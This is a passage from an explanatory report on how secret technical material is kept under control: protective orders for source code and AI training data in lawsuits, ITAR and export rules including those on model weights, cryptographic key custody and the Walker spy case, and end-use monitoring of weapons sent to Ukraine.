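The opposing company's own staff, including its in-house lawyers, never see the code. Its outside lawyers may read it, and they may hire experts to read it who have not worked for either side or a competitor and don't expect to. The lawyers must first send the owner the expert's CV and details of the expert's current employer, clients of the past five years and recent court testimony. The owner has 14 days to object. If the two sides still disagree, the judge decides, and the owner has to prove that the risk of harm from showing the expert the code outweighs the other side's need to do so.

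The code sits on a secured computer in a secured room, usually at the office of the owner's lawyers, with no connection to the internet or to other computers. The other side's reviewers may search the code but not copy it onto any device. The owner may watch them only to prevent copying, because tracking which files they open would reveal their legal strategy.

Visitors can request paper copies of limited portions of the code they need for court filings, expert reports, depositions or the trial. They may not request printouts just to read the code more comfortably. Their side must keep the pages locked up, not scan them, and keep a record of everyone who has inspected any of the code.

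An optional clause, the prosecution bar, prohibits anyone who has seen the code from helping to draft or amend patents in the same field until two years after the case ends. "Prosecuting" a patent means applying for it. Without the bar, someone who remembers a rival's code could word a patent application so that it covers the rival's product, perhaps without meaning to.

### A week in the room

Suppose a small firm with a patent on video compression sues the maker of a streaming program. On Monday 1 March the firm's lawyers send the maker their expert's details. The maker does not object by 15 March, and the expert signs an undertaking to obey the order. The model order sets no notice period for visits, but the two sides have agreed on three working days. On Wednesday 17 March the firm's lawyers book the room for the following week.

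On Monday 22 March the expert hands in her phone and signs the log. She spends two days learning how the code is organized, and finds the function that decides which parts of a picture to send again. On Wednesday and Thursday she traces what the function does and compares each step with the wording of the patent. She notes file names and line numbers.

On Friday she asks for 38 pages. The maker's lawyers object to nine, saying she wants them only so she can study them later. Her side drops the nine rather than argue before the judge. The maker prints the other 29 and stamps each with a serial number, from SRC-0001 to SRC-0029, so that anyone can tell if a page goes missing. The pages go into a locked cabinet at her lawyers' office. Her report quotes 40 lines of code, so her lawyers ask the judge's permission to file it under seal.

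When the case is finally over, her side has 60 days to return or destroy the code and certify in writing that it has done so. But the lawyers may keep an archive copy of her report, including the code it quotes, which they must still keep confidential.

### Arguments over printing

Many of the disputes are about printing, because it is how code leaves the room. The model order sets no maximum number of pages, but lawyers often negotiate limits, for instance on consecutive pages and on the total for the case. In a 2006 patent suit, the same court limited copies instead. According to a law firm's note on the case, K&L Gates' *Collaboration Props., Inc. v. Tandberg ASA* (2006), the court called for one electronic copy, held by the plaintiff's lawyers or expert, and three paper copies in total. This was looser than the later model order in one important way, because the electronic copy left the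 owner's possession.

K&L Gates' *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* summarises a 2013 dispute between Apple and EPL Holdings over the rules for source-code review. The judge kept the model order's printing rule, under which the side that wants printed pages has to justify the request if the code's owner objects, and refused to let EPL make electronic copies. EPL's reviewers had to take notes on an encrypted computer supplied by Apple and could not bring phones, although Apple promised them a landline.

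Some practitioners think such rules have gone too far. Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents* says the party asking for protection should have to show a specific harm, and complains that courts often seem to forget this when source code is involved. It cites a 2012 article by Lydia Pallas Loren and Andy Johnson-Laird on "the overly-protective order". An expert who has to justify every page may miss something, which would benefit the code's owner.

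### What happens to people who break the order

The expert signs an undertaking warning that she could be punished for contempt of court, which can mean a fine or jail. A judge can also make the offending side pay the other's legal costs, treat disputed facts as proven or, in cases of bad faith, decide the lawsuit against it. Lawyers who disobey court orders risk discipline by their state bar, up to the loss of their licence. Most software experts have no such licence, but they depend on law firms hiring them again, and a breach would give the owner of the code in any later case a reason to object to them.

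The best-documented breach happened in Apple's patent suit against Samsung. Samsung's damages expert, David Teece, wrote a report containing the terms of Apple's confidential patent licences with Nokia, Ericsson and others. Samsung's lawyers were allowed to read these terms but its employees were not. The law firm Quinn Emanuel therefore had to black them out before sending the report to Samsung, but a junior lawyer missed some. In March 2012 the firm put the report on a file server and emailed instructions for opening it to more than 90 Samsung employees. Over 200 unauthorised people eventually received it.

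In December 2012, the same junior lawyer noticed the error and told two senior colleagues. One of them asked a single Samsung recipient to delete an email. Nobody told Apple or Nokia, although the protective order required immediate notice.

The breach came to light because of what a Samsung executive, Seungho Ahn, said while negotiating a licence with Nokia in June 2013. According to Nokia's negotiator, Ahn recited the terms of Nokia's licence with Apple and explained that "all information leaks". Ahn later said he had estimated the figure from public sources and only pretended to be certain.

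Judge Paul Grewal of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed more than 20,000 pages of evidence. His *Order Granting Motion for Sanctions* (2014) held that a party can violate a protective order without intending to. He excused the first mistake, which he thought could happen to anyone, but not the hundreds of disclosures that followed. He blamed Quinn Emanuel for having no second check on such sensitive documents and Samsung for circulating litigation papers so widely. But he was not persuaded that Samsung had used the report in its negotiations with Nokia or Ericsson.

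Nokia and Apple proposed severe penalties, including a ban on Quinn Emanuel representing Nokia's opponents for ten years. Grewal called most of the proposals "ludicrously overbroad" and ordered the firm to pay the other side's costs. According to the same court's *Order Denying Samsung's Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of Magistrate Judge* (2015), Samsung and the firm had to pay final sums of $1,145,027.95 to Nokia and $893,825.77 to Apple. The two sides also had to follow a protocol meant to prevent a repeat.

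About $2 million is not much for companies of this size. A commentator at Patently-O (2014) argued that people won't take reasonable care if a breach will probably go unnoticed and costs little when it is discovered. That seems right about large companies, but an individual lawyer or expert has more to fear because the judge's findings are public and name people.

### Why so little seems to leak

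Grewal asked what "magic" lets outside lawyers see a rival's secrets without their client benefiting. He answered, as quoted by Fortune (2014), that secrets stay secret "because counsel and clients alike follow court orders".

The circumstances help them do so. Only a few people read the code, only during one lawsuit, and the owner has approved each expert by name. Both companies are also subject to a judge's authority, unlike the foreign agencies that read Microsoft's code. Each side usually holds the other's secrets too, so either side risks retaliation if it is careless.

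The Samsung breach happened outside any such room. The secret had passed into an expert's report and then into an edited version of that report, and each document had to be protected separately. Source code also passes into these documents when an expert quotes it, so the locked computer protects the bulk of the code much better than the few dozen lines that matter most to the case.

It is unclear how often source code has leaked through lawsuits. The Samsung case concerned licence terms rather than code. There seems to be no public count of protective-order breaches, and courts often seal the filings that would describe the lost material. An expert who remembered a method and reused it for another client three years later would leave almost no trace. The low number of known leaks is therefore decent evidence that people rarely take whole programs, but it shows little about how often they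 reuse what they remember.

### Training data in the AI cases

Authors and publishers suing AI developers needed evidence from training data rather than source code. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and other newspapers followed. They wanted to search the training data to prove the copying.

OpenAI would not hand the data over, but let the newspapers inspect it under a protocol agreed in October 2024. That November, the two sides described the first weeks of inspection in a joint letter to the judge, Ona Wang. OpenAI had stored several hundred terabytes of text for the newspapers and other plaintiffs to search. At 2,000 characters a page, 300 terabytes is about 150 billion pages, far too many for experts to read the way they read code. A single isolated computer would not have been enough either, so OpenAI built a powerful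 virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and protected it with firewalls and a private network. The newspapers' lawyers and experts had to search from a room in San Francisco.

In the letter, the newspapers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They had spent 27 person-days in this "sandbox" and had found millions of their works. OpenAI blamed the disruptions on badly written searches by the newspapers' consultants and said they had asked for hundreds of irrelevant programs, including some that did not exist.

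On 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased programs and search results belonging to newspapers that were suing it for copyright infringement from one of two virtual machines. *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* reports that the newspapers' side had spent over 150 hours searching since the start of the month. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could not use it to show where their articles had gone. Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, put the loss at a week's worth of results. The newspapers said they had no reason to think OpenAI had done it on purpose. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reports that OpenAI denied losing any files and blamed a system change the newspapers had requested.

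Whoever was at fault, the newspapers had stored their own work on a machine that their opponent ran. EPL's reviewers had to accept a similar arrangement when they took notes on Apple's computer. A protocol could avoid this problem by letting reviewers keep an encrypted backup of their results, which need not contain the owner's data.

The newspapers now claim that their experts' months of searching in the sandbox were unnecessary. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI could search its own data for their articles all along and had done so before. OpenAI had told the court in September 2024 that it lacked the tools to search efficiently. The newspapers say that an OpenAI witness contradicted this in April 2026, but the public version of the motion blacks out most of his testimony, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the contradiction is.

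Other courts have handled the data in different ways. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that in January 2025 a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to give lawyers for a group of authors a dataset used to train GPT-4. In the authors' suit against Meta, the company denied that its fine-tuning data, used for later adjustments to a model, consisted of the authors' works. According to eDiscovery Today's *Request for AI Training Data* (2025), Judge Hixson answered that the authors could not prove otherwise "because they don't have them" and granted part of their request. NVIDIA (2025) states that a magistrate judge in a case against the chip maker was stricter, limiting the authors to one dataset, known as the Pile, and to models trained on it.

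The judge in the newspapers' case also ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this endangered its users' privacy, but acknowledged in a blog post, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, that the Times was legally required to keep the data out of public view. In December 2025 OpenAI produced the conversations with over 19 billion redactions. The newspapers say the judge called the result "unusable".

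### Access to the models

The newspapers also wanted to know whether the models had memorised their articles. To find out, they needed to query the models but did not need the weights. A court order gave them one week of free searches on OpenAI's models, according to a letter to the judge from the News Plaintiffs (2025). In the same letter, they asked to inspect Deucalion, a version of a GPT model that Microsoft had trained further and used in its Copilot chatbot. Microsoft had refused because users could reach Deucalion only through other software in the product. The newspapers replied that this software was irrelevant if the model itself contained copies of their articles.

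It is unclear whether any court has ordered a developer to hand over a copy of its model weights. Copyright plaintiffs have little need for one, because output that reproduces an article is better evidence than the weights. But if one developer sued another for stealing its weights, an expert would have to compare the two files. The expert could do that on an isolated computer, much as the model protective order requires for source code. The order's definition of source code covers computer code, formulas and designs but does not mention weights, so the lawyers would be wise to add them before the inspection.

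## Export licences and technology control plans for defence software

American arms export law binds anyone who holds a controlled design, whereas a protective order binds only the few people who see the code in one lawsuit. Even the company that created the design may need a government licence to show its software to one of its own engineers. The main rules are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. They apply to everything on the US Munitions List, from rifles to the software in a fighter jet's radar.

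### Why showing someone a screen can be an export

The ITAR control technical data, meaning information needed to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article. The definition in *22 CFR Part 120* also covers software directly related to a defence article. It does not distinguish between source code and binaries, and it counts a program's algorithms and "logic flow" as software. A flowchart of a missile's guidance program can therefore need the same permission as the program itself. The definition excludes published information and principles commonly taught at universities.

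Sending or taking technical data out of the United States is an export. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the country is also an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. Data can be released through a conversation or by letting someone see it on a screen. Permanent residents and recognised refugees count as US persons, so a company can show them unclassified data without a licence.

If an engineer in Ohio shows radar source code to a colleague who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen, the engineer has exported the code to both Canada and Iran, even though no file has moved. Under the ITAR, the export is to every country where the colleague has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Iran, which is a proscribed country. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover goods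 that also have civilian uses. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that these regulations count only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so under them the colleague would be treated as Canadian.

Deemed export rules exist because a person can memorise a design and take it abroad without customs detecting it. But nationality is a crude measure of that risk, since the rules block loyal foreign engineers and don't restrict disloyal Americans.

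### What the recipient has to promise

An American company that wants to work with a foreign partner over months or years usually needs a technical assistance agreement, a contract that the State Department must approve before it takes effect. Under *22 CFR Part 124*, the contract must specify what data and help the partner will get, how long the agreement lasts and which countries it covers. It must also include several clauses word for word. One forbids the partner to transfer the data, or anything made from it, to another foreign person without permission. Another keeps the government's conditions in force after the agreement ends.

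Retransfer includes sending data to a third country, giving it to a different company in the same country, and putting a defence article to a new use. According to the US Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* to Boeing, three subcontractors in Australia passed classified data between 2017 and 2019 to a contract worker who had moved to an employer not listed on the approval. Boeing promised to correct this but took more than seven months to apply, and its new application also omitted the employer.

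The State Department uses a programme called Blue Lantern to monitor how recipients use American defence exports. Its officials can count missiles in a warehouse, but they have no comparable way to count copies of a file. None of the mandatory clauses requires the partner to return or destroy the data when the agreement ends, though the parties can agree to this. For the most sensitive equipment, the partner must also sign a certificate promising not to pass it on, and if the data is classified, the partner's government normally has to sign as well.

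The State Department can suspend or revoke an export licence without notice if it thinks American foreign policy or security requires this. That power may deter misuse, but it also means that an ally that has kept all its promises can lose support for its weapons.

Britain and Australia have had easier terms since September 2024, when an exemption took effect under AUKUS, their security partnership with the United States. Approved companies and agencies in the three countries can now exchange many defence articles and technical data with each other without a licence for each transfer. Technologies on an excluded list still need individual approval. The standard retransfer clause now refers to this exemption. Companies must still record what they send and to whom, so that officials can check the transfers afterwards.

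### Encrypted files

In December 2019 the State Department published a rule in the Federal Register (2019) under which a properly encrypted transfer does not count as an export. Before that, a company could break the law by backing up a drawing to a cloud server in Ireland, even if nobody there could read it.

The conditions appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*:

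- the data is unclassified;
- the sender encrypts it before it leaves the sender's secure system, and it stays encrypted until it reaches the recipient's;
- the encryption meets US government standards or is at least about as strong as AES-128, a common cipher;
- no third party, including the cloud company, gets the means to decrypt it;
- nobody intentionally sends the data to a proscribed country or stores it there, and it does not come from one.

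The recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States or someone who already has permission to receive the data. The exemption therefore covers sending and storing the data, but a foreign partner still needs a licence to read it. Giving a foreign person the password also requires permission if it would let them see the data.

### A technology control plan, part by part

A licence settles who may have the data. A technology control plan describes how an organisation keeps it from everyone else in the building. American defence contractors with security clearances generally need one if foreign nationals work at a cleared site, and many universities publish templates that researchers fill in for each project. The templates differ in layout but cover much the same ground. In this invented example, a university laboratory writes navigation software for a military drone:

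| Part of the plan | What the laboratory writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | The plan covers the navigation source code, flight-test data and manuals, but not published textbook methods. |
| Named persons | Four researchers may have access. The export office checks their status before they sign, and anyone new must wait for the same check. |
| Physical separation | Work takes place in one room with a card lock. Screens face away from the door, and the last person out wipes the whiteboard. |
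| Network separation | The files stay on a separate encrypted server. Researchers may not use personal email or take project laptops abroad. |
| Marking | Every file and printout carries an export-control notice. |
| Training | Researchers take a course before they get access and repeat it every year. |
| Visitors | Visitors sign in and stay with an escort, and researchers clear their screens first. |
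| Audit | Twice a year, the export office compares the door and server logs with the list of names. |
| End of the project | The laboratory returns the sponsor's data, wipes its drives and certifies this in writing. Researchers must still keep the secrets. |

Locks and logs are easier to put in place than controls on conversation. Suppose a French doctoral student works on a civilian project next door. She can attend the group's seminars on published navigation methods. But if she asks over lunch why the drone drifts in a crosswind, a full answer could be an export to France. No audit would detect that, so the plan depends on the researcher noticing the problem before answering.

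The plan also depends on the laboratory classifying its code correctly. If the laboratory mistakes controlled code for ordinary code, it never writes a plan for that code or takes the other precautions.

### The RTX settlement

Both kinds of failure occurred at RTX, the American defence company that owns Raytheon and Collins Aerospace. In August 2024 it agreed with the US Department of State to pay $200 million over 750 alleged export violations. RTX had disclosed all of them itself, and the department suspended half the penalty on condition that RTX spend the money on compliance, according to the department's *U.S. Department of State Concludes $200 Million Settlement Resolving Export Violations* (2024). Export Compliance Daily's *RTX Gets Record $200M Penalty for Unauthorized Exports, Misclassifications* (2024) reports that this was the department's largest standalone export penalty.

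In May and June 2021 an RTX employee visited his fiancée in Russia with a company laptop holding 152 controlled files, including data on the F-22 and F-35 fighters. When he tried to use it there, RTX's security team received an alert. The team, which was switching to a new tool that had been giving false alarms about location, dismissed it. RTX blocked his access nine days later (Radical Compliance, *RTX Settles Huge Export Controls Mess*, 2024). The company later learned that he had made four earlier trips and taken the laptop on at least one of them. RTX disclosed the case in 2022, and the settlement came more than three years after the 2021 trip.

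Another employee twice took a laptop with missile data to Lebanon. He left the country off his travel request and afterwards wrote that he had been "rerouted" to "Luban", which the reviewer did not recognise as Lebanon. The government concluded that this export harmed national security. RTX did better in 2019, when it froze the drive of a third employee's laptop after the employee tried to log in from Iran.

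Most of the violations were less dramatic and probably did more damage. Rockwell Collins, which joined the group in 2018, had misread the rules and treated military items as ordinary commercial ones. It sent controlled data to Chinese firms so that they could quote for and make circuit boards, which ended up in American military aircraft, including Air Force One. According to a law-firm summary on JD Supra, some of the releases to Chinese employees date from 2014, so the practice went on for years before anyone reported it. The group had already been warned in 2012, when the State Department accused United Technologies, which later bought Rockwell Collins, of much the same failure to work out which of its products the ITAR covered.

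Boeing's case, which it settled for $51 million in 2024, shows how controlled files can leak inside a company through a shared document system. Between 2013 and 2017, three employees in China downloaded controlled files from Boeing's system 25 times. Staff and contractors in 18 other countries or territories did so 80 times up to 2018. The system gave them access they should not have had. Boeing could not say exactly how many people were involved.

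Other companies have made similar mistakes. 3D Systems, which makes parts from customers' designs, regularly emailed blueprints and specifications to a subsidiary's office in China, and agreed a $20 million settlement with the State Department. Precision Castparts was fined $3 million after a subsidiary released technical data to foreign employees, according to the Volkov Law Group's *DDTC Fines Precision Castparts Corp. $3 Million for AECA and ITAR Violations*. In August 2026 BAE Systems' American subsidiary agreed to pay $36 million over 104 charges, including 38 exports of technical data to China, according to Global Sanctions' *BAE Systems’ US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement* (2026). The conduct ran from May 2019 to March 2025, so it continued after the RTX settlement was widely reported.

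These cases came to light almost entirely because the companies reported themselves. The State Department encourages this by reducing charges and penalties, which produces a detailed record. But this approach misses companies that never look for violations, and anyone who takes data deliberately is unlikely to file a disclosure. The fines are also small for companies of this size. RTX's was about 0.3 per cent of its 2023 sales of roughly $69 billion. Losing export privileges altogether is a more serious threat, but the department decided against imposing that on RTX because the company had cooperated.

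### The F-35 and its source code

In the cases so far, a company has held the data. The F-35 fighter raised the question of what a government can demand when it has helped pay for the design. Eight countries joined the United States in funding its development, and Britain was the largest foreign contributor, with about $2 billion.

Britain wanted what it called operational sovereignty, the ability to use, maintain and upgrade its F-35 jets without asking Washington each time. Under the ITAR, the US arms export rules, Washington could delay or withdraw permission for a repair or an upgrade. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not buy the jets unless it got the technology it needed for operational sovereignty. In May President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced that Britain would be able to "successfully operate,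 upgrade, employ, and maintain" the jet. Britain signed up for the next stage of the programme that December.

The promise did not mention source code. In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner, including Britain, would get it. Instead, the United States would make changes to the main software and distribute the new versions to everyone.

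This was consistent with older policy. The ITAR allow companies to help NATO members and a few other allies maintain American equipment without a technical assistance agreement. That exemption excludes source code and design methods, so it does not let companies teach allies how to redesign the equipment.

Instead of the source code, the F-35 partners got the narrower ability to work on the aircraft's mission data files. These files describe the radars and weapons an F-35 might meet so that it can recognise them and avoid or jam them. They are separate from the main program, and a country needs to change them often, for instance when a neighbour buys a new missile system. Partners therefore set up laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where their own staff work on the files with American support. Britain and Australia share one laboratory, and Norway and Italy share another.

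That covers the most frequent changes and lets a country keep some of its knowledge about threats within its own team. But the laboratories are on an American base and use American tools, so they give a partner little independence in a dispute with the United States. In March 2025, when several European buyers worried about this, the programme office denied that the jet had a "kill switch". Even without one, a country that lost access to updates and spare parts would have trouble keeping its jets effective.

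The partners also cannot add a weapon on their own if the main program has to support it. Britain wants its F-35s to carry two European missiles, Meteor and Spear 3, and has to wait for a delayed American software upgrade. Its defence ministry does not expect either to be ready before the early 2030s. Britain operates the jet but does not control the schedule for upgrading it, so whether it obtained operational sovereignty depends on which of these two parts of the 2006 statement one tests.

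Israel, which buys the jet but did not join as a development partner, negotiated different terms. Its version, the F-35I, carries Israeli electronic warfare equipment and an Israeli command-and-control system, and Israel has a specially equipped aircraft for testing its additions. It does not appear to have received the source code either. The additions connect to the American system through agreed interfaces, much as an app runs on a phone whose maker keeps the operating system's code secret. A customer that mainly needs to add functions may find this arrangement more useful than permission to read the source code.

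### Export control of AI models

A general-purpose AI model is not on the Munitions List, but weights that a contractor trained specifically to guide a missile would probably count as technical data. The Commerce Department has jurisdiction over exports of other models.

In January 2025 the department issued the first American export rule aimed at model weights. It covered closed weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which would take a machine doing a billion billion calculations a second about three years. Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with a broad exception for companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries.

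On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule, which also limited exports of AI chips, would have burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

The rule treated weights as a file that might cross a border, as the ITAR treat a blueprint. The Commerce regulations have an encryption provision much like the State Department's. As published on the website of BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs the regulations, the provision covers unclassified "technology" and "software". If weights count as either, a developer could store an encrypted copy on a foreign server without that counting as an export. But a model has to be decrypted to run, so a foreign customer who held the key would effectively have the weights, however well they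 were protected in transit.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* that US officials ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to limit foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models.

The order may have relied on the Commerce Department's power to tell a single company, by letter, that it needs a licence for a particular product. The department used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China in 2022 and 2025, and an order to one developer would fit that pattern. Officials could instead have relied on another provision, though the abandoned 2025 rule is very unlikely to have been the basis.

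Whatever its basis, an order restricting access affects more people than a rule about files, because most users of a closed model never receive the weights. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, the Commerce Department treated giving foreign customers computing power over a network as a service, which does not in itself export the underlying software. Limiting foreign access also requires a developer to know which users are foreign. A chatbot company may know a customer's billing address but seldom knows their nationality, which could explain why Anthropic suspended the models rather than trying to sort its users.

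The same difficulty exists inside a laboratory, because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. If the government applied the deemed export rule to weights, a developer would need licences for some of the people who train its models. Until it had the licences, it would have to keep those people from accessing their colleagues' files. Boeing failed to restrict access to its document library in this way for five years.

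## Custody of cryptographic equipment and monitored weapons

Britain flies the F-35 without having its source code, and governments supply much other secret equipment on similar terms. The recipient may use a cipher machine or a guided missile, but may not open it, copy it or pass it on. The American rules for such items are unusually detailed, and many are public.

### Accounts and named custodians

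To keep custody of cryptographic equipment, the American armed forces assign every cipher machine and every key to a numbered account. A key is the secret value that determines how a machine scrambles a message, and two machines need matching keys to decrypt each other's messages.

The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) requires the commanding officer to appoint an account manager in writing, with one or more alternates who share the responsibility equally. The manager, traditionally called the custodian, must be a member of the armed forces or a civil servant. Contractors can serve only as supervised clerks or witnesses. Inspectors using the military checklist in STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026) check for the custodian's appointment letter.

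When cryptographic material arrives, the custodian records its serial number. U.S. Army custodians record ordinary keys, top-secret keys and hardware separately. A central office keeps its own record of what each account should hold, so a custodian can't hide a loss just by altering the local records. At a Navy watch station, the incoming supervisor and a witness count the material at every change of watch, and both sign the inventory sheet.

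The most sensitive keys are stored so that nobody, including the custodian, can reach them alone. U.S. Army Europe divides the job between a "red" and a "blue" team, and each team initials its own side of the container's check sheet. Units also plan how to destroy their material in an emergency, usually starting with the keys.

### Why keys are kept apart from machines

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the machine. The secrecy should lie in the key, which is easy to change.

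Suppose a hundred ships share a key that changes at midnight, and an enemy captures one of them at ten in the morning with its machine and a week's keys. The official in charge of the network, called the controlling authority, orders the other 99 ships to switch to a reserve key at noon. From then on, the enemy can't use the captured machine to read their messages, but it can still read any it recorded between midnight and noon. If the crew had kept last month's keys, the enemy could also read any messages it recorded last month, which is why units destroy used keys promptly.

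Keeping the key separate from the machine also makes the machine easier to handle. Many modern machines are unclassified until someone loads a key, and then they become as secret as the key. They often have a button that erases the key, and sensors that erase it if anyone opens the case.

This protection depends on the controlling authority knowing that it has lost a key.

### John Walker

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling cryptographic keys to the Soviet Union in 1967. He later recruited Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman, and his own brother and son. For part of the time they were spying, Walker and Whitworth served as custodians in charge of accounts for cryptographic material.

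Walker's spy ring photographed the key lists and put them back. Every serial number was still there at the next count, so nobody had a reason to order a change of keys. In January 1968 North Korea captured the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* with several cipher machines aboard, and the Soviet Union probably got to examine them. Walker's keys would have made those machines far more useful. A Soviet defector later said that the ring had let Moscow read more than a million messages.

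Walker's former wife told the FBI about him in November 1984, and agents arrested him the following May. The accounts had never exposed him. After his arrest, the armed forces tightened their two-person rules, which make it harder for one person to be alone with a key. The rules can still fail if both people are corrupt or if one is careless about watching the other.

Walker's case is the most relevant here to holders of source code or model weights, because an inventory can't detect a theft in which the thief copies the material and leaves the original in place.

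### The EP-3 on Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001*, and returned the aircraft in pieces that July.

The crew had only the flight to Hainan and a short time on the ground to destroy what they carried, and they did not finish. They threw documents out of a hatch, smashed equipment and, after landing, tore up papers by hand, according to StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2003), a summary of a Navy report.

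The official review, published as The Intercept's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment*, found that the crew had thrown most of the keys overboard. But China gained access to sensitive equipment for intercepting communications, large volumes of technical data and policy directives on signals intelligence. The United States could replace any keys the crew had missed, but it had no similar way to undo the exposure of a manual.

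The intelligence losses may have been modest. Jeffrey Richelson, a historian of intelligence quoted in The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), thought the incident might not have been a "seismic event." Emergency destruction worked for the small, light items that mattered most, but much less well for everything else, even though the crew were trying hard to cooperate.

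### Cipher machines in allied hands

The United States also supplies cryptographic equipment to other countries, and how closely it checks depends on the country. The rules are in the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of the manual by which the Pentagon runs its arms transfers:

- NATO members, Australia and New Zealand check the equipment themselves, under their own rules.
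- In other countries that have signed a communications security agreement with Washington, American custodians do the checking, and the arms sales programme pays for them.
- In countries without an agreement, American military staff stationed there do it.

The United States can also withhold the equipment. India refused for years to sign such an agreement, partly out of concern for its independence. Its American-built C-130J transports and P-8I patrol aircraft came with commercial communications equipment instead. India signed in 2018.

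An ally that uses American keys depends on the United States to keep supplying them. If the supply stops, the ally keeps the machines but can no longer use them to talk to American forces. Few owners of shared secrets can end an arrangement so quickly.

### Encryption software after 1996

American law once treated encryption software much like these machines. Until 1996 the arms export rules kept most strong encryption on the Munitions List, so companies generally sold foreigners weakened versions with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find such a key in three and a half hours.

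In November 1996 President Clinton transferred export control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and left military encryption on the Munitions List. He stated in the order that officials controlled encryption software because of what it could do, rather than what a reader might learn from it. The same reasoning would apply to model weights, since a reader can learn little from them. The department lifted most remaining export limits on ordinary commercial encryption products in 2000.

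Companies now export most encryption products under a standing permission called License Exception ENC. A company can usually classify an ordinary product itself, but it may then have to file an annual report, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) says is due by 1 February. For source code that is not public, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception ENC* requires a formal classification request, which takes 30 days, and sales reports every six months. Some compiled products, such as large-scale network equipment, face the same requirements.

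These export rules mostly don't apply to source code that a company publishes for everyone. A vendor that shows its encryption code to one foreign customer can therefore face more paperwork than one that posts it on the internet. The difference makes some sense, because an export rule can do little about code that anyone can download.

Exporters of secret encryption code once also had to share it with their own government. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in an archived answer that they no longer had to submit copies for review.

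### Counting missiles

The Pentagon uses enhanced end-use monitoring for weapons that would be especially dangerous in the wrong hands. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (May 2026) sets out when a weapon qualifies. Officials must consider whether its loss would reveal critical technology or compromise built-in encryption, and whether a terrorist could easily carry and hide it. Monitored equipment has included Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, Javelin anti-tank missiles and night-vision devices.

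In most cases, American inspectors must certify the buyer's storage site before the weapons arrive. American officials in the buyer's country then check the site and count the weapons by serial number every year. For some weapons, the United States also requires American custody or electronic monitoring, and the buyer pays for these extra measures.

All this depends on the buyer's consent. Under a standard Defense Security Cooperation Agency contract clause from 2007, the buyer agreed to permit "scheduled inspections or physical inventories". Headquarters teams arrange their visits weeks ahead and confirm with the host which weapons they want to see at each site. If the host refuses them entry, the immediate result is an unfavourable report.

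Announcing an inspection in advance does little harm with missiles, because a country that has secretly sold a Stinger can't easily produce the one with the right serial number by the day of the visit.

### Ukraine's overdue inventories

The war in Ukraine tested this system. American staff left the country in February 2022, just before thousands of monitored weapons began to arrive. The Pentagon had no procedure for this kind of monitoring in a war zone until that December.

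By 2 June 2023 Ukraine had received monitored items worth about $1.699 billion. Inventories were overdue for items worth more than $1.005 billion, or 59 per cent of the total, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024). The inspectors blamed the delays on a shortage of staff, restrictions on travel inside Ukraine and a poorly maintained database.

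A missile was overdue if nobody had recorded a count of it on time, whether or not it had been diverted. It might have been in a warehouse or on a launcher, a soldier might have fired it months earlier without anyone reporting the serial number, or it might have been stolen. Nobody could tell from the inventory which of these had happened, and the inspectors said that looking for diversion was beyond the scope of their evaluation.

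The share of items overdue for inventory fell from 87 per cent in February 2023 to 60 per cent by June. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) reported that it was down to 12 per cent, worth $200 million, by the end of May 2024, although the total value of the items had grown to $2.61 billion. But 30 per cent of the items that other countries had passed on to Ukraine had no inventory data. Nobody was clearly responsible for telling the American offices in both countries about each approved transfer.

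Much of the improvement came from letting Ukraine count the weapons itself. Its forces agreed to inventory most types every quarter, using barcode scanners, and to report losses within four days. American officials record these items in their database as "Observed by Partner Nation", which correctly identifies who counted them. These counts are much better than none, but they rely on the holder to report its own conduct, including any sale it wanted to hide.

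### Making the weapon hard to open

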